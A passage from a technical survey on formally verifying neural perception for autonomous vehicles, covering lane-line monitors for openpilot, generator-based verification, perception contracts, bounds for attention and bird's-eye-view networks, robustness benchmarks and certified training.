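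A simpler check would protect the vehicle at least as well: run the characterizer on every frame and reject any far-left waypoint when the characterizer outputs "yes". This check needs no proof and also works outside S. With the proof, however, engineers know before release that this conflict can never occur inside S.

No monitor of this kind can check the second assumption, because the vehicle has no label for whether the road bends right. Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it, the claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on any training images the characterizer misses. This probability can overstate how many bends the proof covers, because γ is a share of all images. If 5% of images show right-hand bends and the characterizer misses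 20% of those bends, the proof leaves out that 20% even though γ is only 1%.

The characterizer and the head also read the same features. If the backbone encodes a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the characterizer will probably output "no" and the head will steer left. The vehicle then goes the wrong way without contradicting the proof, because the proof shows only that the head's output is consistent with the features, which may misrepresent the road.

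### Checking openpilot's lane lines against the image

A check that starts from the image can catch such an error. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose that a vehicle's main system submit evidence for each action to a small monitor. The evidence, called a certificate, contains the proposed action, sensor data that support it, and an interpretation of those data. The sensors sign their data so that the main system cannot alter them. The design relies on checking an answer being much simpler than finding it.

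The team tried this on openpilot, whose lane network has about 26 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. The certificate holds the camera image, the two lane lines as quadratic curves seen from above, a matrix for converting between the top-down and camera views, and brightness thresholds. The monitor applies two tests:

- The geometric test requires the lines to be roughly parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on US freeways.
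- The conformance test highlights edges and bright areas in the image, projects each proposed line into it, and searches for the place where a filter of that shape matches best. The best match must lie on the proposed line and be strong enough.

On recorded openpilot drives, which included a rainy night and roads other than highways, the monitor caught several wrong lane estimates, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. Some of these errors were hard to see in the camera image but obvious in a top-down view. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, while a camera recording 20 frames per second produces a frame every 0.05 seconds. The paper reports that the monitor was right in most cases but gives no rates for missed errors or false alarms.

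On a model car, extra strips of tape misled a simple lane detector, and the monitor rejected every bad line. In a separate security test, the monitor detected four simulated attacks: false lane lines, altered images, old images and missing certificates.

The monitor also rejected lane lines when too little of the markings was visible. In one scene, cars queuing at a traffic light hid them, and in another the paint was too faded. In the security prototype, a rejection sends a stop command, which could be dangerous in moving traffic. Jackson and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several frames, and add that automated driving may require better road markings.

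Accepting a false line is the more serious error. Some Tesla cars have swerved towards concrete barriers, apparently because a strip of sunlight looked like a lane line. The monitor rejected the one such image the team tried, but the team acknowledges that a similar image could pass both tests. They so built a version that also requires lidar points on each lane line to lie on the road surface. On the model car, this version rejected a strip of tape that looked like a normal lane line in the camera image but was on a raised platform.

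This version has to rely on the main system's estimate of the road surface. Both versions also take the conversion matrix from the system they are checking, and a wrong matrix could make two converging lines look parallel from above.

### What the team verified

The lane monitor has 325 lines of code, including library code, and the model car's lane detector has 1,072. The monitor's advantage over openpilot is greater than this threefold difference suggests, because the model car's detector, unlike openpilot, uses no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues did not formally verify the monitor. They argue only that its small size and classical methods make verification more feasible.

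They did verify a lidar monitor, which checks that lidar points beyond the stopping distance cover the lane densely enough to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain width and height. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the code that filters out snowflakes and prepares the certificate. They proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used the Z3 solver to check a lemma about gaps between points on a line, for up to 99 points.

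The paper appears to slightly understate how tall an obstacle can be and still go unnoticed. If neighbouring rows of points may be 20 cm apart and each point may lie up to 5 cm above or below its row, the paper puts the limit at 25 cm for sufficiently wide obstacles. But the gap is 30 cm if the points in the upper row are all 5 cm too high and those in the lower row 5 cm too low, so the limit should count the deviation twice. The error is in the step from the specification to real obstacles, so the code still meets its specification. The solver could not have detected the error because the lemma covers only one dimension.

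### Replacing pixels with scene parameters

Placing a generative network in front of the perception network also shrinks the verification problem. The generator turns a few scene parameters into an image, so the verifier only has to consider ranges of those parameters. The correct answer is often one of the parameters, which solves much of the problem of specifying what the perception network should output.

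Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied this to a network that estimates a vehicle's distance d from a lane marking. Their generator G takes d and the vehicle's angle θ to the marking, and produces a 16 × 16 pixel image. For the perception network P, the property is

|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 m

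for every d and θ in a given range. This is a real lane property with a ground truth that moves with the vehicle. The perception network is tiny, though, with about 4,200 parameters according to its layer sizes.

The team trained both networks on 10,000 simulated images, reduced to black and white. They divided positions from about 0.4 to 3 m left of the marking, over a range of angles, into 400 cells. The solver proved the property in 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took 208 hours, with up to five cells processed at once. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers know which position causes the error without interpreting an image.

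A second experiment used a slightly different perception network and allowed the lane marking to have a gap, which the generator controlled through an extra learned parameter. The solver proved only 89 of 242 cells, even with a looser tolerance of 0.5 m.

The vehicle-distance benchmark in the 2026 competition uses the same idea at a larger scale. Its generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and the images are at most 64 × 64 pixels. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools each proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The network that predicts the distance is also the discriminator from the generator's training, so the benchmark does not test an independent perception system.

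Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verified two networks that steer a simulated car from images without outputting lane lines. They compressed 80 × 64 grey images to eight learned numbers and grouped the compressed images by steering angle. For each group, they took the smallest convex region containing sampled points and enlarged it slightly. α,β-CROWN then checked whether every image generated from that region led to steering in the correct range, for example to the left or between two set values.

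The tool proved all five properties for both networks on clean images, in under a second each. With changes in brightness or motion blur, it proved 45 of 50 cases. Verifying brightness changes directly on the pixels took roughly seven to eleven times as long.

How much these proofs show about correct steering depends on how the images were grouped. The text describes grouping them by the steering the simulator recorded, but a formula selects them by the network's own output. If the formula is right, the network already meets the requirement on the images used to build each region, and the proof mainly shows that it behaves consistently between them.

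All of these guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. With two parameters, Serrano and colleagues' generator can produce only a thin surface in the 256-dimensional space of 16 × 16 images, and a real camera image x will almost never lie exactly on it. For the lane example, the error on a real image satisfies

|P(x) − d| ≤ |P(x) − P(G(d, θ))| + |P(G(d, θ)) − d|.

The proof bounds only the second term. The first term depends on how much the real image differs from the generated one and how strongly that difference affects the network's output. Parameshwaran and Wang assume a bound on this effect, aiming for about 1% of the steering output, but such a bound comes from measurements on available images. A shadow, a tar seam or a second set of markings could have an effect larger than the bound.

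### Perception contracts

Perception contracts bound the network's error instead of describing its input images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a map from the vehicle's true state to a set of possible perception outputs. The network's real outputs must lie in this set under the relevant conditions, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe whichever of these outputs it receives.

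Suppose e is the vehicle's true offset from the lane centre in metres, ê is the network's estimate, and the controller corrects half of the estimated offset at each step. The new offset is then e − ê/2. To keep it within 0.3 m of the centre, the estimate must satisfy

2e − 0.6 ≤ ê ≤ 2e + 0.6.

When the vehicle is at the centre, the estimate may be wrong by up to 0.6 m in either direction. When the vehicle is 0.3 m to the right, any estimate from 0 to 1.2 m to the right is acceptable, so the network mainly has to put the vehicle on the correct side. A uniform error limit would not capture this difference.

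The controller's part of the contract can be proven because it involves only a short program and a model of the vehicle, but the network's part comes from data. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) generate contracts automatically for an electric vehicle's lane-tracking system and a farm robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts also hold up well on test images recorded while the systems run.

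Hsieh, Li and colleagues expected full verification of perception models to remain difficult, so in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* they built approximations of those models from safety requirements, data and an analysis of the software that uses the models' outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, describe a contract as a specification for testing the network. Their method refines the contract and can reveal conditions that may break it, such as a low sun during an aircraft's landing approach.

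*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* says that contracts can be used to prove that a car stays in its lane. This holds as long as every output stays within the contract, and testing on images can show that this is likely but cannot prove it.

A controller also cannot look up the contract while driving, because the vehicle's true state is unknown. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns the reverse map, also from data, from the perceived value to the possible error, so that the controller can allow for that error.

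### Combining the parts into one argument

These methods could be combined to argue that a vehicle stays in its lane on right-hand bends:

| Step | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone assumption | On every right-hand bend, the characterizer answers "yes" | Labelled images |
| Monitor | The current frame's neuron values lie in S | Exact check on every frame |
| Verified head | No values in S combine a "yes" with a waypoint outside the contract | Proof |
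| Controller | Any waypoint within the contract keeps the vehicle in its lane | Proof for a vehicle model, whose accuracy rests on data |

If all four claims hold, the vehicle stays in its lane on every frame that the monitor accepts. The vehicle needs a separate safe response for rejected frames, and developers have to use data to show that such frames are rare enough for the system to be usable.

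The Audi result is too weak for this argument because a contract for a right-hand bend would have to rule out going straight as well as steering far left.

The backbone assumption would limit the overall guarantee even if the proof about the head were stronger. If the characterizer recognised 3,000 independent test images of right-hand bends without an error, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 0.1% of such bends. The training images cannot count towards the 3,000, because the method requires a perfect score on them. Thousands of consecutive frames from one stretch of motorway cannot count either, because they are far from independent.

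An image check like the one for openpilot could catch some of the backbone's errors by comparing the planned path with the markings in each frame. It would be least useful where markings are worn or hidden, which is probably also where a lane network is more likely to make mistakes.

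## Vision transformers and bird's-eye-view networks

Most of the proofs described so far concern networks built from convolutions and ReLUs. Many newer perception networks also use attention, which is harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the image. Bird's-eye-view (BEV) networks, which merge images from several cameras into one top-down map, add operations that are even harder to bound.

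### How self-attention works

A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token i, it scores every token j against it, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

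outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ.

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and n is the number of tokens. The second step, softmax, makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. A layer usually runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel.

A convolution's weights are fixed after training, so linear bounds pass through it exactly. The attention weights aᵢⱼ change with the image, so a verifier has to bound products of two uncertain quantities, first in the scores and again in the average. The number of scores also grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 32 × 32 image cut into 8-pixel patches has 16 tokens and 256 scores per head. A 1024 × 2048 street image cut into 16-pixel patches has 8,192 tokens and 67 million scores per head.

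### Products of two uncertain quantities

If q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1 that are always equal because they come from the same patch, their product is a square and lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic treats q and k as independent, so it allows q = 1 with k = −1 and returns [−1, 1].

Linear bounds don't help here, although they solved the similar problem of x − x for ReLUs. A linear lower bound on qk must hold everywhere in the square, including at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the product is −1. Averaging the conditions at those two points shows that the bound is at most −1 at the centre of the square, where q = k = 0 and the true product is 0.

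An attention score sums d such products. With d = 64 and q equal to k in every component, the true score lies between 0 and 8, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −8 to 8. Softmax then exponentiates the score, so a term that actually ranges from 1 to 2,981 appears to range from 0.0003 to 2,981.

The first verifiers for transformers bounded each product with planes of this kind. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) constructs tighter bounds for these dot products, on the grounds that they occur throughout a transformer and strongly affect the final result.

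### Softmax and layer normalisation

Bounds on softmax become loose when a verifier doesn't enforce the constraint that the weights add up to 1. For example, if two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, either weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, but bounding the weights separately allows anything from 2.4 to 17.6.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) removes this loss for given score ranges. Raising a token's score raises the average if the token's value is above the average and lowers it if the value is below. The largest average therefore occurs when every token whose value is above some threshold has its highest possible score and every other token has its lowest. With 16 tokens, the verifier needs to try about 16 thresholds instead of 65,536 combinations of high and low scores. In the example, it returns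 exactly 10.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone, so any further improvement has to use how the scores depend on each other or on the values. On attention models for digits, clothing and small photographs, their verifier matched or beat α-CROWN and branch-and-bound baselines with much less computation.

Layer normalisation, which standard transformers apply in every layer, subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. If a token has two features, t and −t, with t between 1 and 2, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is t, so the normalised features are always 1 and −1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately divides [1, 2] by [1, 2] and gets [0.5, 2] for the first feature. If the perturbation can make all the features nearly equal, the denominator can get close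 to zero and the bound becomes very large. Batch normalisation avoids this problem because its mean and standard deviation are constants after training.

### Which step makes attention hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the product of query and key, rather than softmax as researchers often assume, makes attention hard to verify. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time, even with softmax included. If the query also varies and the tokens lie in boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Pixel noise over a whole image is the second case, because it changes the patch that supplies the query along with all the others.

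Ataei's own method bounds the products jointly. In the example, where q and k both equal the input u, it represents u² by a variable Y with u² ≤ Y ≤ 1, which gives the correct range of [0, 1]. For a whole head, Y becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs, and a semidefinite program (an optimisation over such matrices) finds the bound.

The overestimate shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius halves the head's true movement but cuts the overestimate to a quarter, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small perturbations. With interval bounds, the overestimate only halves, so it stays the same fraction of the true movement however small the radius. Nobody has established how fast the overestimate shrinks for the existing linear verifiers. When one of them fails on a transformer, engineers therefore can't tell whether the bound is loose or the network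 is fragile.

Ataei's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every attention head of the language model GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, each certificate covers only one head, and the perturbations apply to tokens that have already passed through layer normalisation. A proof about an image classifier would also have to carry the bounds through the normalisation and from one layer to the next.

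### Branching without a kink

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes each half exactly linear, but no split point does this for exponentials, products or divisions. GenBaB, which Ladner and colleagues list among the techniques in α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, including these.

A verifier can tighten its linear bounds by dividing the range of an uncertain quantity and computing new bounds on each part. For x² on [−1, 1], the upper line is 1 and the parallel lower line is 0, so the gap between them is 1. If the range is split at zero, the lines on the right half are x and x − 1/4, and the gap is 1/4. Each further halving divides the gap by four, but the gap never reaches zero. The verifier must also select which of many thousands of operations to split, and where.

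In the example with q = k, splitting at zero leaves q and k both positive or both negative. Even plain interval arithmetic then bounds their product by [0, 1] on each half, which is exact. This works only if the verifier applies the split to both factors. If it narrows q to [0, 1] but leaves k at [−1, 1], the bound is still [−1, 1].

### The vision transformer benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark for the annual competition from its work on GenBaB. The benchmark contains two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and three attention heads each. One has two layers and 16-pixel patches, so it processes only four tokens, and the other has three layers and 8-pixel patches. The team kept the networks shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation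 because verification is so difficult.

Both networks were also trained on adversarial examples, and the three-layer network's training included a small penalty on interval bounds. The networks classify only 60% and 62% of unperturbed test images correctly.

Each colour value may change by up to one grey level, and a tool has 100 seconds per image. The 200 problems exclude images on which a strong attack succeeded and images that simple bound propagation could verify, so the results below do not give the share of all test images that can be verified.

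| Tool (2026) | Problems proven, of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score needs confirmation. It returned "proven" after 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on all 200 problems, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not decide. The competition marks a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools. On two other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. It also solved only 49 of 200 problems on convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN. All 200 proofs may be correct, but 123 is the safer figure because it excludes the 77 problems that α,β-CROWN could not decide.

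Those CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and the same input size and time limit, yet α,β-CROWN solved a larger share of their problems. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks selected their images differently, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network with attention is to verify.

Verification is also easier when fewer inputs can vary. The competition's vehicle-distance benchmark has vision transformers too, but the best tools settled all but one of its problems because only five input values can vary, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

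### From several cameras to one map

A bird's-eye-view (BEV) network first runs an ordinary image backbone on each camera's images, then transfers the features to a grid of cells on the ground around the vehicle. Later layers find vehicles or lane markings on this grid. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao et al., 2025) compares networks that draw lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road edges from such grids. Several of these networks use the camera-to-grid stage of BEVFormer, a widely used transformer design.

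The backbone is the most familiar part. Hao's team use ResNet50, and existing relaxations cover its convolutions, ReLUs and single max-pooling layer. The obstacle is the size of the network and its input. ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters, and the six cameras in the nuScenes driving data together record 25.9 million colour values per frame, over 8,000 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Networks usually shrink the images first, but the input is still larger than a CIFAR-10 image. Limiting the perturbation to one camera helps more, because the features from the other five are then constant.

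A camera image does not directly show how far away things are, so the Lift-Splat design uses depth-weighted projection. For each image location, the network predicts a probability for each of several dozen distances. It multiplies the location's features by each probability, places the results at the corresponding distances along the line of sight, and sums those that fall in the same ground cell.

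The camera's calibration fixes which cell each result is added to, so the addition is linear. The only nonlinear steps left are the softmax over distances and the products, and relaxations exist for both. However, six feature maps of 16 × 44 locations, with 60 distances and 64 features per location, require about 16 million products. Bounding each distance separately also ignores the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. If a feature of 2 belongs either 20 m or 21 m away, with each probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the amounts added to the two cells always total 2. Separate bounds allow any total from 1.6 to 2.4.

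**Deformable attention.** BEVFormer works in the opposite direction, from ground cells to camera images. For each cell, it projects a few points at different heights into the images and samples the features near them. A small layer uses the cell's current features to predict an offset for each sampling position and a weight for each sample. This removes the query-key product, but the sampling positions now depend on the input.

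The reading positions usually fall between feature locations, so the network interpolates. Suppose three neighbouring locations hold the values 0, 10 and 0, and the network reads at the middle one. If the position can shift by a tenth of the distance to the next location, the result lies between 9 and 10. If it can shift by the whole distance, the result can be anything from 0 to 10, and the bound no longer shows whether anything is there. When a position can move by five locations in each direction, the result can depend on up to 12 × 12 = 144 locations.

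A verifier could in principle handle input-dependent reading positions with existing relaxations. In one dimension, the weight of location i for a reading at position p is max(0, 1 − |p − i|), which a few ReLUs can express. In two dimensions, each term is the product of a horizontal weight, a vertical weight and a feature, all three uncertain, and the bounds on such products would loosen quickly. Ladner and colleagues list transformers and recurrent networks among the architectures α,β-CROWN supports, but their examples do not include input-dependent reading positions.

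BEVFormer's first layer is an exception because its cells do not yet contain anything from the current images. If the earlier frames are fixed, the reading positions are constants and interpolation is linear. The positions begin to vary with the current images in the second layer.

BEVFormer also uses the previous frame's map to compute the current one, after shifting the earlier map to account for the vehicle's movement. This helps it estimate speeds and track hidden objects.

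The simplest specification treats the earlier map as a recorded constant. The proof then takes no more computation than one for a single frame, but it doesn't cover disturbances that last longer than a frame, such as dirt on a lens. If several frames can vary, the verifier must analyze a chain of network copies, one for each frame. If the bounds doubled in width with each frame, they would be about a thousand times wider after ten frames, even if the disturbance's effect on the real network soon faded.

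An inductive proof would cover any number of frames. It would require a set of maps such that, whenever the previous map is in the set, the next one is too. Control engineers use this technique for systems with a handful of state variables, but a map of 200 × 200 cells with 256 features each has 10.2 million variables.

Hao's network, RoboMap, builds one map from the cameras and another from lidar, turns every cell of both into a token, and applies full self-attention to all the tokens. The competition's small transformers use the same operation, but two maps of 50 × 100 cells would give RoboMap 10,000 tokens and 100 million attention scores per head. Storing one linear bound per score, with a coefficient for each of the 25.9 million colour values, would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ numbers. The lidar branch also uses SECOND's sparse convolutions, whose occupied cells can change with the input.

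### Guarantees that treat the network as a black box

ObjectSeeker and Liu's sampling method avoid these relaxations because they use only a network's outputs. Both have worked on detectors with attention, ObjectSeeker on one with a Swin backbone (a vision transformer) and Liu's method on YOLO11.

Randomized smoothing could be applied to a BEV network in the same way, but it would require at least a hundred runs per frame. If the network keeps a memory of earlier frames and the noise affects those frames too, each noisy copy needs its own history, so certifying one frame requires at least a hundred runs of the whole sequence.

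### What corruption benchmarks measure

The BEV robustness studies that Hao and colleagues review are benchmarks, attacks and attempts to build more resilient models. RoboBEV tests BEV perception under corrupted inputs, MapBench does the same for map-building networks, and Robo3D covers lidar-based detection and segmentation. Like the camera-radar tests, these benchmarks measure accuracy only at selected settings.

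Hao's team adds a benchmark with 13 corruptions of nuScenes data, each at three severity levels. Two affect only the cameras, two only the lidar, and nine affect both. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each network keeps, averaged over the three levels. MapTR is an existing camera-lidar network, and this version of RoboMap adds the attention-based fusion, randomly masked training data, and training with one sensor missing.

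| Corruption | MapTR | RoboMap |
|---|---|---|
| Camera failure | 79% | 93% |
| Lost camera frames | 75% | 93% |
| Lost camera frames and lidar interference | 54% | 78% |
| Fog | 68% | 69% |
| Snow | 20% | 24% |
| Camera and lidar misaligned in space | 69% | 63% |
| Camera and lidar out of step in time | 77% | 73% |
| Average of all 13 | 70% | 79% |

RoboMap has a higher mean average precision on clean data (71.5% compared with 62.5%), so it still scores slightly higher under spatial misalignment (about 45% compared with 43%), although it loses a larger share of its precision. The improvement is mostly in the missing-camera cases that its training imitates. In snow, both networks lose at least three quarters of their accuracy. Adding only the new fusion module lowered MapTR's average from 70% to 67%, so the extra attention did not make the network more robust without the changes to training.

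Some of these corruptions can be checked exhaustively without a verifier. If a dead camera always delivers a black image, six cameras have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of working and dead cameras. For a recorded frame, running the network on all 64 is as conclusive as a proof. If the network also uses three earlier frames, and cameras can drop out and return between frames, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations.

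Camera misalignment is a better candidate for formal verification. A calibration error in one camera has only six parameters, three for position and three for rotation, so a verifier could split their ranges as IoUCert does for brightness. But the error also changes the geometry that the projection treats as fixed. In Lift-Splat, a small rotation can push a feature across a cell border and change the map abruptly. In BEVFormer, the same rotation shifts the positions where the network samples image features, even in the first layer.

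## Training detectors and segmentation networks to be verifiable

Verifiers often fail on large networks because their bounds are too loose, and tightening the bounds takes more computation. Developers can instead train a network so that even a crude method gives tight bounds. This works for image classifiers but makes them considerably less accurate. Researchers working on detectors have more often used less demanding measures, such as using simpler layers and retraining on failures.

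### Putting the worst case into the loss

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training images. Robust training tries to reduce the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, which is too hard to compute exactly for every image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the usual substitutes. Adversarial training uses the loss on a perturbed image found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the highest loss because a stronger attack might find a higher one. Certified training uses an upper bound, usually computed by plain interval propagation.

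Suppose the intervals for a stop-sign image put the stop-sign score in [2, 4] and the speed-limit score in [1, 3]. The worst-case margin is 2 − 3 = −1. If mᵢ is the worst-case margin over wrong class i, the certified loss is

log(1 + exp(−m₁) + exp(−m₂) + …).

With one wrong class, this gives a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.31 for the scores at the centres of the two ranges. Training can reduce the loss by moving the scores apart or by narrowing the ranges. If the ranges shrink to [2.8, 3.2] and [1.8, 2.2], the margin becomes 0.6 and the loss 0.44. A positive margin also proves that the network's prediction for the image is robust. Calculating the margin takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

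Training can shrink the ranges without changing what the network computes. If two neurons both copy an input x between −1 and 1, then 3 times the first minus 2 times the second equals x, but interval arithmetic gives it the range [−5, 5]. Half the first plus half the second also equals x, and its interval is exactly [−1, 1]. An ordinary loss is the same for both sets of weights, whereas the certified loss is lower for the second, so certified training helps make crude bounds tight. The certified loss also discourages the subtractions that networks often use to compare features, which explains part of the drop in accuracy.

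Linear relaxations give tighter bounds than intervals, yet networks trained with them consistently do worse than networks trained with intervals. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the training problem less smooth and harder to optimise.

Certified training also needs a gentle start. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original recipe, which increases the perturbation radius over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Newer methods mix attacks and intervals throughout. MTL-IBP minimises

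α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss,

while SABR propagates intervals only through a small box around the attacked image. Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with a comparison to a second network, which they have already trained on attacks. Their network has to give the same answers on attacked images as the second one gives on clean images.

These mixtures are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier has to check the network after training.

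### The price for image classifiers

Ladner and colleagues list six classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which the competition uses as hard test cases. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more channels per layer. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The verifier's time limit was 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and L-infinity radius | Network | Correct on clean images | Certified | Undecided |
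|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks easily exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training at a radius of two grey levels raises the error rate on unperturbed images from under 10% to about 15%. At eight grey levels, the error rate on these images is over 40%.

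The wide network at 2/255 appears less robust than the narrow one, but the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would score 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%. The verifier can therefore limit how much robustness is proven, even after training designed to make verification easy.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from poor tuning. Kaulen and colleagues searched each method's settings for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For most methods, they found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, although a trade-off remained. SABR generally did best when clean accuracy had priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did. They also found that recent methods improved on earlier ones by less than originally reported, especially at larger radii.

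### Certified losses for detectors and segmentation networks

A detector's loss has terms for each box's position, class and confidence that an object is present. Verifiable training can replace each term with its worst case. The class term works as in a classifier. The position term could be 1 minus the lowest possible IoU, which VerifIoU's 16 corner boxes give exactly for known coordinate ranges. The confidence term would use the lower bound on confidence for the box that should detect the object and the upper bound for every box that should detect nothing.

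The empty boxes could easily dominate the loss. Suppose each of 844 empty boxes has a raw confidence score of −5, a confidence of 0.7%, and the intervals allow the score to move by 3 either way, which raises the upper bound on confidence to 12%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the total for these boxes rises from 5.7 to 107. No single perturbation is likely to raise all 844 scores at once, but the sum adds their upper bounds as if one could. Training would then suppress confidence everywhere, including on real objects, unless the designer gave these terms less weight.

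*Towards Certified Object Detectors* (Nirala and Sarkar, 2025) applied interval bounds to a YOLO runway detector. According to Brückner and colleagues, its verifier does not branch, was tested on toy models, and does not support the multi-scale prediction heads, nonlinear box formulas or anchor structure of detectors such as SSD and YOLO. A verifier that does not branch cannot refine bounds that are too loose, as plain interval bounds were for Cohen's runway network, so it depends heavily on how the network was trained.

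The certified loss has the same difficulty in segmentation, where it would sum a separate worst case for each of two million pixels. The street-scene networks with guarantees for all perturbations within a radius are trained without this loss. Massena's team limit the Lipschitz constant during training, and Fischer's team train on noisy images for smoothing.

The most encouraging result for a driving sensor comes from Lorenz's team, whose interval training on point clouds lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. But their network only labels single objects.

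### Simpler layers, smaller images and smaller weights

Of the changes whose effect on accuracy has been measured, replacing max pooling with average pooling reduces it the least. Brückner's team found almost no loss of accuracy for YOLOv3-tiny at an IoU threshold of 0.5. On a stricter measure, which averages precision over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the average-pooling network scored 40.9% and the max-pooling network 41.7%. The team tuned each network's training separately, with 400 passes through the data for average pooling and 800 for max pooling, so the small difference may not be due to pooling alone.

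How much average pooling helps depends on the perturbation. Under horizontal motion blur of size 0.5, the verifier proved 50 of 50 images with average pooling and 49 with max pooling, but average pooling cut the mean time from 637 seconds to 32. For brightness changes of the same size, the verifier proved 47 images with average pooling and none with max pooling.

Shrinking the image costs far more accuracy:

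| YOLOv3-tiny with average pooling | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision, IoU threshold 0.5 | 86.6% | 98.8% |
| Mean average precision, thresholds 0.5 to 0.95 | 40.9% | 71.2% |
| Images proven, brightness limit 0.5 | 47 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Mean time, brightness limit 0.5 | 90 s | 593 s |

The smaller network is easier to verify, but its boxes are much less accurate. The team also had to crop the photographs because of the low resolution, so that each runway was at least 10 pixels in size. A street detector could not rely on such cropping for a distant pedestrian, because the pedestrian's location in the image is unknown before detection.

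The competition's scaled-down YOLOv2 has a much smaller backbone and was trained on attacked images with an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Reducing this sum narrows the interval of a neuron's possible outputs. If every input to a neuron can vary by ε, its output can vary by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) in either direction. Unlike the certified loss, the penalty treats all weights alike, whether or not they matter for the worst case. The competition report gives no detection accuracy for this network, so the effect of these changes on accuracy is unclear.

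### ROSAR: retraining on counterexamples

Another approach is to find inputs on which a detector fails and train on them. Aubard and colleagues did this with a small YOLOX detector that locates harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. They used only the attack built into α,β-CROWN, and treated the property as satisfied if the attack found no counterexample within two minutes.

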